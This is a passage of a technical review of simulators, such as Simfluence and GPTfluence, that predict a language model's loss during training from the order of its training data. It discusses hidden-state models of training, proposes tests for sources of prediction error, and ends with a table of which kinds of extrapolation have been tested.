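The simulator receives the same loss and batch in both cases, so it must make the same prediction. If the two cases are equally common, the best prediction is 0.625, which is off by 0.375 each time. More logs or a more flexible equation would not reduce this error.

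The effect of a small training step on a language model's test loss depends on the gradients of the test example and the batch, as in the approximation behind TracIn-CP. Models with the same loss can have very different gradients, so a simulator that uses only the current loss and the next batch could be exact only if every model that a run could reach at that loss responded to the batch in the same way. There is no reason to expect that of models with billions of parameters.

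If the initial parameters are fixed and training has no randomness, the batches used so far completely determine the current parameters. A simulator that used more of the past curriculum could therefore, in principle, predict losses more accurately. Giving GPTfluence more past losses on the same test question barely helped, probably because those losses contain little information about the parameters beyond what the current loss provides.

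To measure this source of error, a developer could compare steps that start from the same loss and use the same batch but follow different histories. Existing logs contain almost no such pairs. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose a batch of four from a pool of 100 examples, so among the 1,280 steps used to fit Simfluence on a small task, the expected number of pairs with identical batches is about 0.2. The developer would have to save checkpoints with the same test loss from different runs, then train each on the same batch at the same learning rate. Half the mean squared difference between the new losses would be the lowest squared one-step error possible for a simulator of this kind. Repeating the step from a single checkpoint would show how much of that error is due to chance.

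Another test takes less compute because it uses existing logs. If the one-step errors tend to have the same sign on the step after a particular example, that example has a delayed effect that the simulator fails to predict. Adam's running average of gradients should produce effects like this.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides evidence that models with equal losses can behave very differently later. Models pretrained with different seeds differed in how well they generalised after fine-tuning, even when compared at the same pretraining loss.

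The paper then paired the initial parameters of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained a model for each of the 90 combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its initial parameters did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other initial parameters (0.02). The seed with the best original score averaged only 0.15 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, while the paper's better seeds never scored below 0.31. A good result depended on the combination, though chance may account for some of this because each combination was pretrained only once. Still, a simulator that receives the data order but not the initial parameters could hardly have predicted which order would work well.

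### Hidden-state models of training

A hidden Markov model can describe aspects of training that the loss leaves out. In such a model, a process moves between a small number of states that can't be observed directly, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to neural network training in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. For each of several tasks, they trained a network with 40 different seeds. At each checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics of the network's weights, including their average size and variance, then used the sequences of statistics to assign every checkpoint to a state.

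One task was addition modulo 113. Every network first memorised its training examples, but some learned to add new numbers thousands of epochs earlier than others. The fastest runs went directly from the memorising state to the final one, while slower runs passed through one or two extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours. On the direct route, the L2 norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, fell by 1.68 standard deviations. In the first change of state on two slower routes, it fell by 0.59 on one and 2.08 on the other. The training loss was already near zero in the memorising state, so it could not have shown which runs would generalise first. The size of the weights gave some indication, although the experiment does not prove that it caused the difference.

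The share of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in when it learned the task. Hu and colleagues point out that this uses the states from the whole run, so it is not a forecast. Part of the close fit is probably automatic, because a run that generalises late spends more time in the states before generalisation.

How much the seed mattered depended on the design of the network and its training. Adding a normalisation layer and using smaller batches made the addition network learn about 30 times as fast and removed the detours. An unmodified image classifier followed the same sequence of states with all 40 seeds. Without two of its stabilising components, it learned the task by either a fast route, which took an average of 3,530 steps, or a slow one, which took 7,260. A simulator that ignores the initial parameters may therefore make small errors when the training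 recipe is stable and large ones when it is unstable.

van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to pretraining, with five states. Apart from the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, all the runs went through the states in one sequence, and runs of the same size usually changed state at similar steps. The two unusual runs departed from this sequence long before their accuracy dropped. One of them also stood out in the study by Nishida and colleagues, where the kinds of text that influenced it followed a different pattern over training.

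The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, but this figure depends heavily on the two failed runs. A regression with four independent counts and only ten runs would also explain about 44% of the variation on average by chance. For the 160-million-parameter model, the time spent in each state explained 3%. Even for the largest model, a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

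Elgaar and Amiri also used a hidden Markov model to find the training phases that appeared in both shuffled and sorted runs. Separately, they measured gradient noise relative to the average gradient. In models with 14 million to 70 million parameters, random order generally gave noisier gradients than sorted text. A simulator fitted to shuffled runs would learn each example's effect under those noisier conditions, and that effect might differ when the data is sorted.

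None of these hidden-state models takes a curriculum as input, so they can't simulate a new order. A simulator could use the same idea by tracking a few statistics of the weights, or the losses on many other texts, alongside the loss it predicts. It would then have to predict how each batch changes those quantities too, and errors in those predictions would also build up.

### Tests for three other causes

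If the simulator's inputs omit the learning rate, its one-step errors should show a pattern when plotted against the step number. Suppose the true loss falls by 0.04 per step at first, and this amount shrinks steadily to zero over 64 steps because the learning rate does. An additive simulator fitted to such runs would predict a fall of 0.02 at every step, so its one-step errors would start at +0.02 and end at −0.02. The predicted loss would be too high by 0.32 halfway through but exactly right at the end, so checking only the final loss would miss the problem.

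Diminishing returns can produce the same pattern, since a model usually learns less from each example as training continues. The developer would need a second set of runs with a constant learning rate to see whether the trend disappears. Chai and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly in every run, so a developer can't use their logs to distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse which of two data orders works better.

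For prerequisites, the test is to train on one example, on the other, and on both. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the falls in test loss after training on each example alone, and $D_{12}$ the fall after training on example 1 and then example 2. With one example per batch, Simfluence-Linear's equation implies

$$D_{12} = D_2 + A_2 D_1$$

If example 1 lowers the loss and $A_2$ is at most 1, the predicted joint effect can't exceed the sum of the separate effects. But when one example is a prerequisite for learning from another, as with Paris, France and Europe, the joint effect is larger than the sum. A joint effect clearly larger than the sum would therefore be strong evidence of something the simulator can't represent.

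The developer would have to repeat this test several times. If the final loss varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects has a standard deviation of about $1.7s$. Guu and colleagues don't report such a test.

Poor text features should make a simulator's predictions worse for unseen examples than for familiar ones, as happened with GPTfluence. But fitting the simulator to too few texts, or to a different kind of text, could cause the same gap. A developer could test the equation separately by fitting Simfluence-Linear, which ignores the text, to logs that include the new examples. If it predicted held-out runs well, the equation would be adequate, and the features or the data used to fit them would be at fault. If it also failed, better features would probably not solve the problem.

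GPTfluence's results on finding wrong labels are also weak evidence that its influences describe individual examples correctly. Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review sentences and ranked the examples by the $\alpha$ that GPTfluence computed for each example's effect on itself. This ranking found about as many wrong labels as random selection and slightly fewer than TracIn-CP. However, the classifier was more accurate when they used this ranking to correct labels and then retrained it.

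### Which kinds of extrapolation researchers have tested

Most explanations of the published prediction errors are inferences. Guu and colleagues don't trace any measured error to a particular limitation of their simulator. Chai and colleagues don't test why GPTfluence does badly on new examples, so compounding errors in $\alpha$ and a shortage of different texts are unconfirmed explanations.

The published results show more clearly where the simulators have been tested. In the table, "held" means that predictions on held-out data beat a simple baseline or an older method, or ranked the losses well. These labels are judgements based on the published numbers. The tests of Simfluence and GPTfluence on new random orders also used new selections of examples, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

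The last column adds results from systems that perform part of the same task. AirRep predicts how a set of training examples affects the final loss, while NeuNeu, NCPL and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol forecast whole runs without using a list of training examples.

| Kind of extrapolation | Simfluence | GPTfluence | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order | Tested and held, best with IA3 | Tested and held | FUT: tested and held, against a weak baseline |
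| Structured order | Untested | Untested | FUT: tested and held for orders found by search, with 64 or more batches |
| Unseen training examples | Untested, as it has no parameters for them | Tested and failed, except for rankings in fine-tuning | NeuNeu: tested and held on one new dataset |
| Unseen test examples | Untested, as each needs its own simulator | Tested and failed | AirRep: tested and held, with modest correlations |
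| New learning-rate schedule | Untested | Untested | GPT-5.6 Sol: tested and failed |
| Larger model | Untested | Untested | NCPL: tested and held |
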